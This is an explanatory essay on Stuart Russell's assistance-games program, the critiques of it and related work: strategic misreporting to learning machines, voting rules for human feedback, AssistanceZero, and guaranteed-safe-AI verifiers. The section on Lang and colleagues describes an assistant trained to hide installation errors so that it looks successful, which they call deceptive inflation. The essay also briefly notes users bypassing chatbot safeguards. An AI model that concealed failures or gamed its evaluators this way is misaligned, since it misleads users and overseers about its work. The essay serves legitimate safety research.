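*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2020) examines the problem of people misrepresenting what they want. In its main setting, several people each perform a task while the machine watches. The machine infers what they want and then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so they may perform the task in a misleading way.

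The link with voting is a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. A procedure is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that every such procedure is a random mixture of two unattractive kinds, those that allow only two possible outcomes and those in which one person chooses.

With only two options, neither Ann nor Ben can gain by lying if the machine asks each of them only for a favourite. But the machine then has one vote for X, one for Y, and no way to tell that Ann has more at stake.

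Exaggeration can be easy when there are more options. Many methods for learning from demonstrations in effect match the average of what people show them. If Ann sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and Ben sets it to 24, such a machine would settle on 22. Ben can get his 24 by setting it to 28 instead. Fickinger and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best misleading demonstration in much larger problems, so designers can't count on manipulation being too hard to work out. In a grid-world test in the July version of the paper (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the simulated person did best by being honest when the other person had similar tastes and by misleading the machine when they wanted something quite different.

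Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users' tweets. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments, and they lost nothing by feeding it extreme material.

The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people performing them. In this "collegial" mechanism, each person maximizes

β × (value of their own demonstration) + (value of what the machine then does)

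where β measures how much the demonstration matters to them compared with the machine's later action. If all values are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is the best strategy under any learning rule once β exceeds M. For a single choice, the reason is simple. Pretending to prefer something else costs a person at least 1 in their own work, multiplied by β, while the machine's action can repay them at most M.

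This condition is demanding because, with values up to 10, people's own work must matter to them more than ten times as much as the machine's contribution. In the December paper's simulation, the strategic person had an incentive to be honest once β was above 100. A lower β still helps. In a plurality vote with three people and three options, a third of the possible utility functions give a person a reason to vote strategically when the demonstration has no consequences for that person. The share falls to a ninth when the demonstration matters as much as the machine's action. The authors suggest that Tay would have avoided its fate if it had learned from people's work accounts.

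The remedy weakens as the machine becomes more useful. According to the July version, the demonstrations carry less weight the more often the machine acts afterwards. If people train a machine for a week and it then works for them for years, they have a strong reason to mislead it during that week.

Honest demonstrations may also reveal only what people like best. Suppose Ann values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would demonstrate it. So Fickinger and colleagues add a mechanism in which the machine carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which leads people to choose options in order of preference. They prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible total, but that limit rises with the number of options.

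To compare people, the July version assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same total. On that assumption, Ann's 10 and Ben's 6 both become 1, and X and Y tie. The mechanism reduces lying, but the comparison between people still rests on an assumption. The paper says that its methods apply to fairly simple problems and that preventing manipulation in general remains an open problem.

### Choosing a voting rule

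Russell returned to the subject in a position paper with eleven co-authors, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024). It discusses a common way of training language models, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. When those people disagree, the training combines their judgements by a rule that perhaps nobody chose deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences.

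The choice matters a great deal. They give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majorities between each pair of options, which form a cycle here because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

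No rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, a rule must make one person a dictator if it meets three conditions: it turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and it compares two options only by how people rank those two. Harsanyi escapes this result by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but that brings back the problem of comparing the strength of Ann's preferences with Ben's.

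According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, the standard training method ranks answers as the Borda count would, given unlimited data and complete freedom in scoring the answers. That favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the Borda count's result. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a plurality vote in which 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its vote splits 26 to 26 and the Indian restaurant wins with 48. This matters in practice because chatbots often produce several answers that differ only in wording.

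They also discuss people who exaggerate. Suppose three people rate an answer, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what he wanted. The median stays at 6, so he gains nothing by lying. But Harsanyi's argument calls for a sum, which is the average multiplied by the number of people and so is open to the same exaggeration. The median resists lying because it ignores how extreme the ratings are, and a utilitarian machine needs that information.

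One proposal from Conitzer and colleagues is to have a jury rank each set of answers and to combine the rankings by a stated rule. Another is to train a model that predicts how different people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. The second resembles Russell's 2019 suggestion that machines could learn a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Conitzer and colleagues don't say which rule developers should use or whose preferences should count, though they note that others may have to speak for small children and animals. They consider building separate systems for groups that disagree, but warn that those systems might come into conflict.

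### Everyone, or the owner?

ERR's 2026 summary of Russell's views describes a machine that serves all humanity, not just its user. The remark is made in connection with chatbots that flatter people and concerns what a machine should do when it lacks knowledge.

In 2019 Russell took a more mixed position, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell argued that a robot serving only its owner, Harriet, would find countless ways to benefit her at other people's expense without breaking the law, such as cutting in line at the checkout. But he also thought that nobody would buy a purely altruistic robot, so it would need some loyalty to Harriet in particular, perhaps in proportion to what she had paid for it. The 2026 summary doesn't mention this loyalty, but it is only one sentence by a journalist, so the omission is weak evidence that Russell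 has given up the idea.

Hanson objects that any extra weight for the owner brings the problem back. If Robbie counts Harriet's welfare three times, depriving a stranger of something worth 10 to give Harriet something worth 5 scores 15 − 10 = +5. Hanson also thinks the danger is smaller than Russell fears, because if nearly everyone has a robot, the robots will watch one another for cheating. That may work if the robots are about equally capable, but it may work less well if a few people own much better ones.

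Russell had already acknowledged in 2019 that his theory considered only one human, and social choice theory fills that gap. Filling it changes what the program asks of designers. Russell said that he did not want to put values into machines, but choosing a voting rule, weighting people's interests and excluding malicious wishes are all value judgements, and a machine cannot make them simply by learning more about what people want.

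The word "beneficial" also becomes harder to interpret. In the one-person game, a proof that the machine is beneficial shows that the human is better off with it. With many people, an action that raises Ann's payoff by 10 and lowers Ben's by 3 increases the total by 7 but leaves Ben worse off.

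## Does the program apply to large language models?

In an assistance game, the designer starts by giving the machine a range of possible human preferences, a probability for each, and a rule for learning more. Nobody does this when building a large language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers build these models through deep learning, which Russell (2023) explained to a US Senate forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*. They start with a circuit that has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and make quintillions of small changes to those numbers so that the circuit performs better on a vast body of data. Russell called the resulting systems black boxes because people can look inside them but cannot understand most of what they find.

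So the program could survive every objection to its theory and still have nothing to offer the companies that build today's AI.

### Choosing a program by what it does

Rohin Shah defends assistance games as a description of what people should want from AI, but he doesn't work on them, mainly because of how deep learning works. He describes it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, with the intelligence in the program that the search finds. To be safe in Russell's sense, that program would have to keep track of what it doesn't know about people's wishes and learn more by watching them. But developers only constrain what the program does on the training examples, and many different programs behave the same way on those examples.

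Suppose developers train an assistant to ask before deleting a file. One program might ask because it calculates that the user may still want the file, and another because deleting without asking lowered its score. The two behave identically throughout training, but they could act differently when clearing out a server that no user is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that what a person wants can't be determined from behaviour alone, and the same is true of how a machine chooses.

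Yudkowsky made a broader claim in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the 2022 exchange that also covered shutdown. He imagined instructing an AI to maximize staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. Anyone who knew how to write goals into a machine could do this easily, but "we do not know how to tell the AI this". Scott Alexander contrasted modern AI with an earlier success of inverse reinforcement learning, in which engineers wrote a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown quantities and an algorithm filled them in from a skilled pilot's flying. That model had a place for what the algorithm learned, but a language model has no obvious place for a prior over human preferences.

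The AI researcher Richard Ngo is harsher. He thinks Russell's proposal misses nearly all the problems he expects on the realistic routes to human-level AI, and that other researchers are pessimistic about it partly because Russell is unusually sceptical of deep learning. Much of this disagreement is about which technology will produce human-level AI. Shah says he would be keen on assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

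### Russell's bet on modular AI

Russell replied in 2022 that the objection holds only for systems based on deep learning. Future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people can program, because it works better or because people choose it for safety. He pointed to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It uses neural networks but also searches through possible moves, as older game programs did, and its programmers could state its goal exactly.

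Yudkowsky accepted this for games, where the programmers know the whole environment, but denied that it carries over to the outside world. Programmers can write a formula that scores a webcam image and train a machine to raise the score, but they don't know how to direct the machine at the actual paperclips in front of the camera. Holding a photograph of paperclips up to the lens might score as well as real ones.

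Russell's reply rested on a forecast he had made that spring in "If We Succeed". He thought it likely that "in the coming decade" AI would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which a single network learns everything from raw input to final output. Developers would return to systems made of separate parts with well-defined meanings, built on logic and probability, and would use deep learning mainly to connect those parts to raw data from cameras and other sensors. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example and acknowledged that many in the field disagreed.

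He had several reasons. Deep learning often failed in unfamiliar conditions and needed far more data than a person does, and these weaknesses might cause flagship projects like self-driving cars to fail. He also thought circuits were a poor way to express general knowledge. A system that represents its knowledge explicitly is easier to analyse, can learn from fewer examples, and improves when someone tells it a fact. People would not have to write all that knowledge by hand, since scientific knowledge is also modular and people learned it from data.

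If he is right, Shah's objection is much weaker, because designers could install a module that holds probabilities over human preferences and inspect it. But so far AI has moved toward end-to-end training, which Russell called the dominant approach in his Senate statement. In his late 2026 interview with ERR, he said researchers had found something that more or less works and were rushing ahead with that one idea. Developers do connect language models to browsers and other software, which are modules of a kind, but a trained network still controls when to use them and how to interpret the results.

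The forecast runs to about 2032, so it could still come true, but one argument for it has weakened. In 2022 Russell described machines' understanding of language as "brittle and often parrot-like". In February 2026, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he called the flexibility of language models unprecedented in the history of AI. He named two big advances of the previous year: systems that can tackle more complex problems and agents that can act in the world.

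He nevertheless put artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in every area, "several major breakthroughs away". He rejected the idea that larger models and more computing power will produce real intelligence, because this way of learning uses data so inefficiently that brute force would require an astronomical increase in computation. In his 2022 essay, he likewise called for breakthroughs in making decisions over long timescales and in using accumulated knowledge to learn. His claim about AGI is hard to test, since he didn't say in the interview which breakthroughs were missing or how anyone would recognize them.

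Russell's argument to ERR is more historical. Before general-purpose computers, people wired up circuits to carry out particular calculations. Once they had programming languages, they stopped wiring circuits and wrote programs, which are far more powerful. Deep learning has gone back to circuits, which Russell finds rather strange, though he knows why. A computer can improve a circuit gradually by adjusting its numbers slightly and checking whether the result is better, but it can't do this with a program because a small change usually breaks it. He would like researchers to look for programming languages whose programs tolerate small changes, so that computers could train programs too.

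He also compared the enthusiasm for language models to the mid-1980s boom in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Some researchers kept working on neural networks through that boom, and without them there would be no language models today. This history is a good reason to keep other lines of research alive, but it doesn't show that the current boom will end as the last one did. Russell told ERR only that there are arguments that the older technology could turn out to be the right direction. In 2022 he had said a return to modular AI was likely within ten years.

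Assistance games require good methods for handling explicit probabilities over a huge range of possible preferences. Shah expects human-level AI to arrive before researchers have these methods, so they may come too late for the program, if they come at all.

### Machines that imitate people

Since 2023 Russell has separately argued that language models may acquire human-like goals in their initial training, when they learn to imitate what people write. People write for reasons, such as to persuade someone or sell something, and a model that imitates them well may acquire similar goals. According to his Senate statement, nobody can determine what those goals are or what might activate them.

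In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell explained why human goals would be dangerous in a machine. Some are "common" goals, such as limiting climate change, which please everyone no matter who achieves them. Others are "indexical" goals, which refer to whoever has them. Russell wants to drink coffee in the morning, and a robot that drinks the coffee has not helped him. Wanting to rule the universe is also indexical. He said that people have many indexical goals, and that machines with such goals become "arbitrarily bad" as they grow more capable.

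The coffee example comes from *Human Compatible*, where Russell used it to describe the machine he hoped to build, but he now uses it to argue against the machines companies are building.

In the King Midas problem, people choose the objective, but nobody chooses it when a language model learns by imitation. In his Senate statement, Russell calls the situation with language models "worse" for this reason. People can correct a mistake in a written objective, but a language model contains no written objective for them to correct. Russell's usual remedy, making the machine uncertain about its objective, is also unavailable because designers don't control what the objective is.

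In February 2026, at an event in New Delhi, he called the technology of training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that "papering over that problem" wouldn't fix it. Mint (2026) reported the remark without his reasons, but the imitation argument would explain it.

He hasn't dropped the older critique. He also talked about King Midas in New Delhi, and he was still criticizing the standard model in his interview with ERR. The two criticisms apply to different stages of training. After a model has learned to imitate text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it helpful, polite, and willing to refuse certain requests. ERR's summary attributes chatbots' flattery to this later stage, which rewards answers that users like. A language model can therefore pick up unwanted goals by imitating people, and reinforcement learning can then train it toward a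 badly chosen objective.

Russell says cautiously that models "may" absorb human goals. A system might instead reproduce the words of an ambitious person without having the ambition, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

Michael Cohen of Berkeley and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind think imitation is one of the safer ways to build AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they point out that no human has ever gained control over all of humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. Training a machine to imitate people well therefore pushes it away from doing both, because that would make it a very poor imitation.

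Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would turn on people anyway. According to one, which they trace to Yudkowsky, good prediction requires part of the program to decide where to direct attention, and that part could best achieve its goal of accurate prediction by taking over the world's resources. They reply that the part's choices have only had visible effects inside the computer's calculation, and that its work ends when the prediction is finished. The simplest account of its own effects would leave out the rest of the world, so it would have no reason to seize anything.

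This is a serious answer to the claim that imitation alone would lead to extinction, but Russell's worry is wider. He told the Senate forum that chatbots with human-like goals of persuasion might gradually make millions of people more hostile to China, and so make nuclear war more likely. Human history is also evidence only about people acting at human speed, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Once developers add reinforcement learning, training also rewards things other than resembling a person.

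Despite their debate, Russell and his critics agree that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about human preferences into a language model. Russell accepts this when he calls language models black boxes with unknown objectives. Shah concludes that safety researchers need other methods, while Russell concludes that developers need to build a different kind of AI system.

### Judging only what one can see

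Russell and his colleagues have also studied the later stage of training mathematically. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm infers a reward function from people's comparisons of a model's answers. Earlier analyses assumed that people can see everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when people can't. Someone who rates a ChatGPT answer, for example, usually hasn't seen the web pages it drew on.

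Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth +10 to the user, a failed one is worth −10 because it breaks something, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. The installation has a 0.3 chance of success. When the user sees no messages, she assumes the assistant did nothing.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the user |
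|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | 0 |
| Tries, and shows any errors | −4 | −4 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −4 | 3 |

The user would be best off if the assistant did nothing, but her feedback trains it to try the installation and hide the failures. Making her suspicious of blank logs wouldn't help here, because an assistant that does nothing always produces a blank log too.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which each state of the world always produces the same observation. Let J be the true average value of the assistant's behaviour and J_obs its apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

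J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

With unlimited feedback, training favours the behaviour with the highest J_obs. If that behaviour is truly worse than the best available, its J is lower but its J_obs is at least as high, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ has gone up, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has gone down at some cost to the user, which they call overjustification, or both. In the table, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 7. An assistant overjustifies when it fills the screen with long logs to prove it did the work, though the user would prefer a short message.

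The theorem shows which behaviour training would select, but it does not measure how often real models deceive people. It also assumes a single evaluator who errs only at random, an assumption Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

One possible fix is to tell the algorithm what the evaluator could see and what she would have believed. If designers know this exactly, her feedback is sometimes enough to identify the best behaviour. In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback resolves the ambiguity, and the resulting behaviour can be arbitrarily far from the best.

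This result supports the program's case against current practice, but it also exposes a weakness in the program itself. Lang and colleagues treat human feedback as a special case of assistance in which the evaluator's only actions are her comparisons. Training goes wrong because the algorithm wrongly models her as seeing everything. An assistance game with the same error in its model of people would have the same problem.

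### A house-building assistant

Until 2025 the program's supporters had little evidence that assistance games could work with deep learning on large problems. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and six Berkeley colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, tried a much harder problem. They created a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person and an assistant build a house together, block by block, but only the person can see the plan.

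The building site is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten kinds of block, counting air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. An action scores +1 if it brings the building one step closer to the plan and −1 if it moves the building one step further away. Both players share the score.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because without the plan it usually put blocks in the wrong place and lost points. The best version built 7 percent of the house, and to get that result they had to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from building.

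Their own algorithm extends AlphaZero, the program Russell had mentioned to Yudkowsky. AlphaZero plans by searching through future moves, but it needs to know the goal and what each move leads to. An assistant knows neither the plan nor what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from the history of the game, along with promising actions and the score still to come. It chooses each action as follows:

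1. It picks a possible action for the assistant, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried in this search.
2. It draws a likely action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the new state of the building and estimates the score by averaging over the possible plans.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, asks the network how well things should go from there, and updates its estimates for the actions that led to it.
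5. After many such runs, it favours the action it tried most often.

After each round of games, training adjusts the network's predictions to match the real plans, the person's real actions, the scores and the results of the search.

Uncertainty about the goal affects behaviour in the third step. Suppose the network gives an empty spot a 0.7 probability of needing a stone block and a 0.3 probability of staying empty. Placing a stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the assistant has a reason to place it. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, the average would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

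The assistant also needs a model of people to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games and compared eight models. Those that only pursued the goal, including one close to Boltzmann rationality, predicted real people's actions badly, built far too fast, and produced the worst assistants. The chosen model combines imitation of the recorded players with planning. It finished 75 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people and 99 or 100 percent for the models that only pursued the goal. These results support the critics who say that the program depends on an accurate account of how people behave, but they also show that a modest amount of data can provide one for a simple task.

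For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two assistants by methods like those used for language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a builder would do next, much as a coding tool completes a programmer's line. The other started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With the simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
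|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then played the game. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and participants were not told which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others like them.

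These results weaken Shah's point about methods, because the algorithm does handle explicit probabilities over an enormous range of goals. But it does so by having the network predict each of the 1,100 places in the grid separately. This shortcut works because the score adds up block by block, and what people want from life doesn't divide up so neatly.

Shah's main objection still stands. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3 percent of the house compared with 27.0 percent with the search on. So a network can learn to act like an uncertain assistant without using its probabilities about the plan when it acts. That is convenient for the engineers, but it means they can judge the network only by its behaviour on houses similar to those in training. The experiment also covers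 only a case Yudkowsky had already conceded, since the programmers know everything about the grid and can state exactly what counts as a finished house. During the game, nobody's wishes change and nobody tries to switch the assistant off.

The comparison with industry practice is also incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to apply to this game. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a person can't easily judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

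They end by sketching how to train a language model in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it wouldn't know the task at first, and little reason to fool the user, since the judge would score the real result. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user hasn't noticed.

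The sketch addresses the problem that Lang and colleagues found, provided that the judge has information that the user can't see. But the judge would itself be a language model, the kind of system Russell calls a black box, and it would score the assistant against a written description of what the user wants. If that description omits something the user cares about, the King Midas problem recurs.

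## What is provable safety meant to prove?

Since 2023 Russell has promoted, alongside assistance games, a second approach that is also called "provable" but requires a different proof. Engineers would prove that a particular system, perhaps one containing a language model, keeps the risk of harm below a stated limit. This approach may work even for language models, because the machine does not have to be uncertain about human preferences.

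### Two kinds of proof

The theorems of 2016 to 2019 show that an idealized agent has good incentives, but they do not establish whether an actual robot solves the assistance game or has a bug.

The later work is about actual systems. Engineers take a specific machine, write down what it must not do, and prove that it complies. Russell noted in his 2022 essay that such verification is already routine for chip designs before production, and for software and security protocols before they are used where the stakes are high.

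In the off-switch example, the incentive theorem shows that an ideal machine would have an incentive to let people switch it off. An engineer's proof might show that pressing the switch cuts the power, whatever the machine's incentives. Both are needed, because the switch is useless if its wiring is faulty or if the machine talks people out of pressing it.

Russell presented both ideas in his May 2023 slides, *Safe AI*. He listed the results about assistance games and then called for "well-founded AI". Engineers would build a system from parts with well-defined meanings, derive the system's behaviour from those parts, and run the system on verified software. Computers would run only programs that carried a certificate of safety.

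In his July 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell treated provable benefit and provable safety as the same goal. He said that the only option is "AI systems that are provably beneficial", and that this means "we need formal mathematical guarantees and a lot of apparatus around that". In 2019 he had wanted a proof that people are better off with the machine than without it. A guarantee against harm is weaker, since a machine that never does anything may well satisfy it.

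### "Make safe AI"

In the same talk, Russell called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap and said people should make safe AI instead. He used a version of this slogan as the title of an article, "Make AI safe or make safe AI?" The article quotes the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, so Russell wrote it no earlier than November 2023. *Red Lines*, a blog post by AG (2025), comments on the article. A London Futurists podcast interview with Russell, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, also took its title from the slogan.

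Developers who try to "make AI safe" train a powerful system first and then correct whatever bad behaviour they find, whereas to "make safe AI" they would choose a design whose safety they can establish before release. This idea predates the slogan "make safe AI", since Russell already intended his 2019 program for people designing AI rather than people facing a finished machine.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Russell co-wrote with sixteen others, draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

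The same paper explains why testing alone is not enough for dangerous AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Rare failures also take a lot of testing to rule out. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is a 63 percent chance that its true rate is below one per million miles. Reaching 95 percent takes about three million failure-free miles, or about 30 million for a rate below one per 10 million miles. The result holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

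### World model, specification, verifier

The Bletchley summit also helped bring the paper about. Russell, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark credit it with showing them how similar their plans were. They gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
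- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Let π be the system's policy, meaning how it acts given everything it has observed, and let m be the world model. The specification φ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a DNA synthesizer makes a dangerous virus. The verifier computes or bounds φ(π, m), and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range, such as below 1 in 10 million. Ideally, the public would deliberate about what range to permit.

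The world model may give a set of probabilities instead of a single one when nobody knows the odds. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 trips, and the car fails to stop once in every 10,000 such cases. The risk per trip is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, and a careful verifier has to use the higher figure.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people in a similar way. The model can list what a person might do without predicting what they will do, and the verifier then checks every possibility. This avoids having to separate people's wishes from their mistakes, which was the unsolved problem in learning preferences. But the more actions the model allows, the less the verifier can prove. For example, if the model allows pedestrians to throw themselves under a car's wheels, the verifier can't certify any moving car as safe.

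The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The grades don't measure how feasible it is.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known science | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
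| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Logic, with neural networks linking some terms to the world | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
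| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A search that covers every input in the end and tries the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

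Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level in one column doesn't make up for a low one in another. For example, a flawless proof that relies on a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator.

The paper's eight examples vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is translating a program from one programming language to another. The new program must do what the old one did and be free of certain security holes. The world model need only cover the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. Researchers had already solved simple cases.

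A self-driving car is a harder case, with an ordered set of rules and a world model that includes weather, other road users and their preferences. A monitor checks during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a simpler backup controller takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe.

The more ambitious specifications require a household robot to work while "ensuring no harm comes to humans" and a climate agent to keep the climate stable and ecosystems healthy. Both only name a goal, which someone would still have to define.

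The approach doesn't depend on how developers built the AI, so even a black box can produce the outputs if every one must pass the verifier. This avoids the difficulty with language models, but it fits awkwardly with Russell's slogan, because putting a checker around a black box looks a lot like making AI safe. He could reply that the safe AI is the whole system, including the checker.

### A bolder version

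Eight months earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AGI. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. Neither founded Russell's program, so their stronger claims are not his, although both later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper with him.

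They do credit Russell with making a strong case for one of their main tools, proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The proof may be very hard to find, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. People could therefore use a proof written by an AI they don't trust.

Tegmark and Omohundro would first let AI systems learn a skill, then have AI turn what they learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. Hardware would run only code whose proof it had checked. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. In their example, terrorists want to make and spread a virus, but each step requires its own proof of safety. The design program will not design the virus, computer chips will not run an uncertified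 program, the DNA synthesizer will not make the sequence, and the drones will not fly.

Their central argument is that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. That is true, but a proof shows only that something is impossible under certain assumptions, as Russell had pointed out in 2019 with his example of the keyboard eavesdroppers. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious. They want a range of methods, including testing, and think there may be other ways to obtain guarantees.

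### One in ten million

Suppose a verifier proves that a system has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster, according to its world model. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something vital. Write p for the proven limit, m for the probability of an omission, and q for the probability of disaster if there is one. Then

P(disaster) ≤ (1 − m) × p + m × q

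With p = 0.0000001 and m = 0.01, nearly all the risk comes from the second term:

| Chance of disaster if the model omits something vital | Overall limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 in 100 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 100,000 |

The proof does not constrain q, so a cautious engineer has to assume its worst value, which makes her real assurance 100,000 times weaker than the proven figure. A proof a thousand times stronger would not change any row of the table. A better model would help, but the 1 percent is somebody's estimate rather than the result of a theorem.

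Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives only a (1 − ε)ⁿ assurance in the real world. For a system that acts once an hour, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a model error each time, the assurance is 99.8 percent for a day and 42 percent for a year.

They suggest letting the system run only for a limited time before someone verifies it again. This helps if the new check can detect that the world no longer matches the model, but rerunning the same proof with the same model would achieve nothing. They also want the model to include its own uncertainty, which covers the doubts its designers can list but not the things they never thought of.

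### Can anyone model a virus or a person?

The most detailed criticism comes from Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about 80 percent of that risk.

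Biology is much harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.

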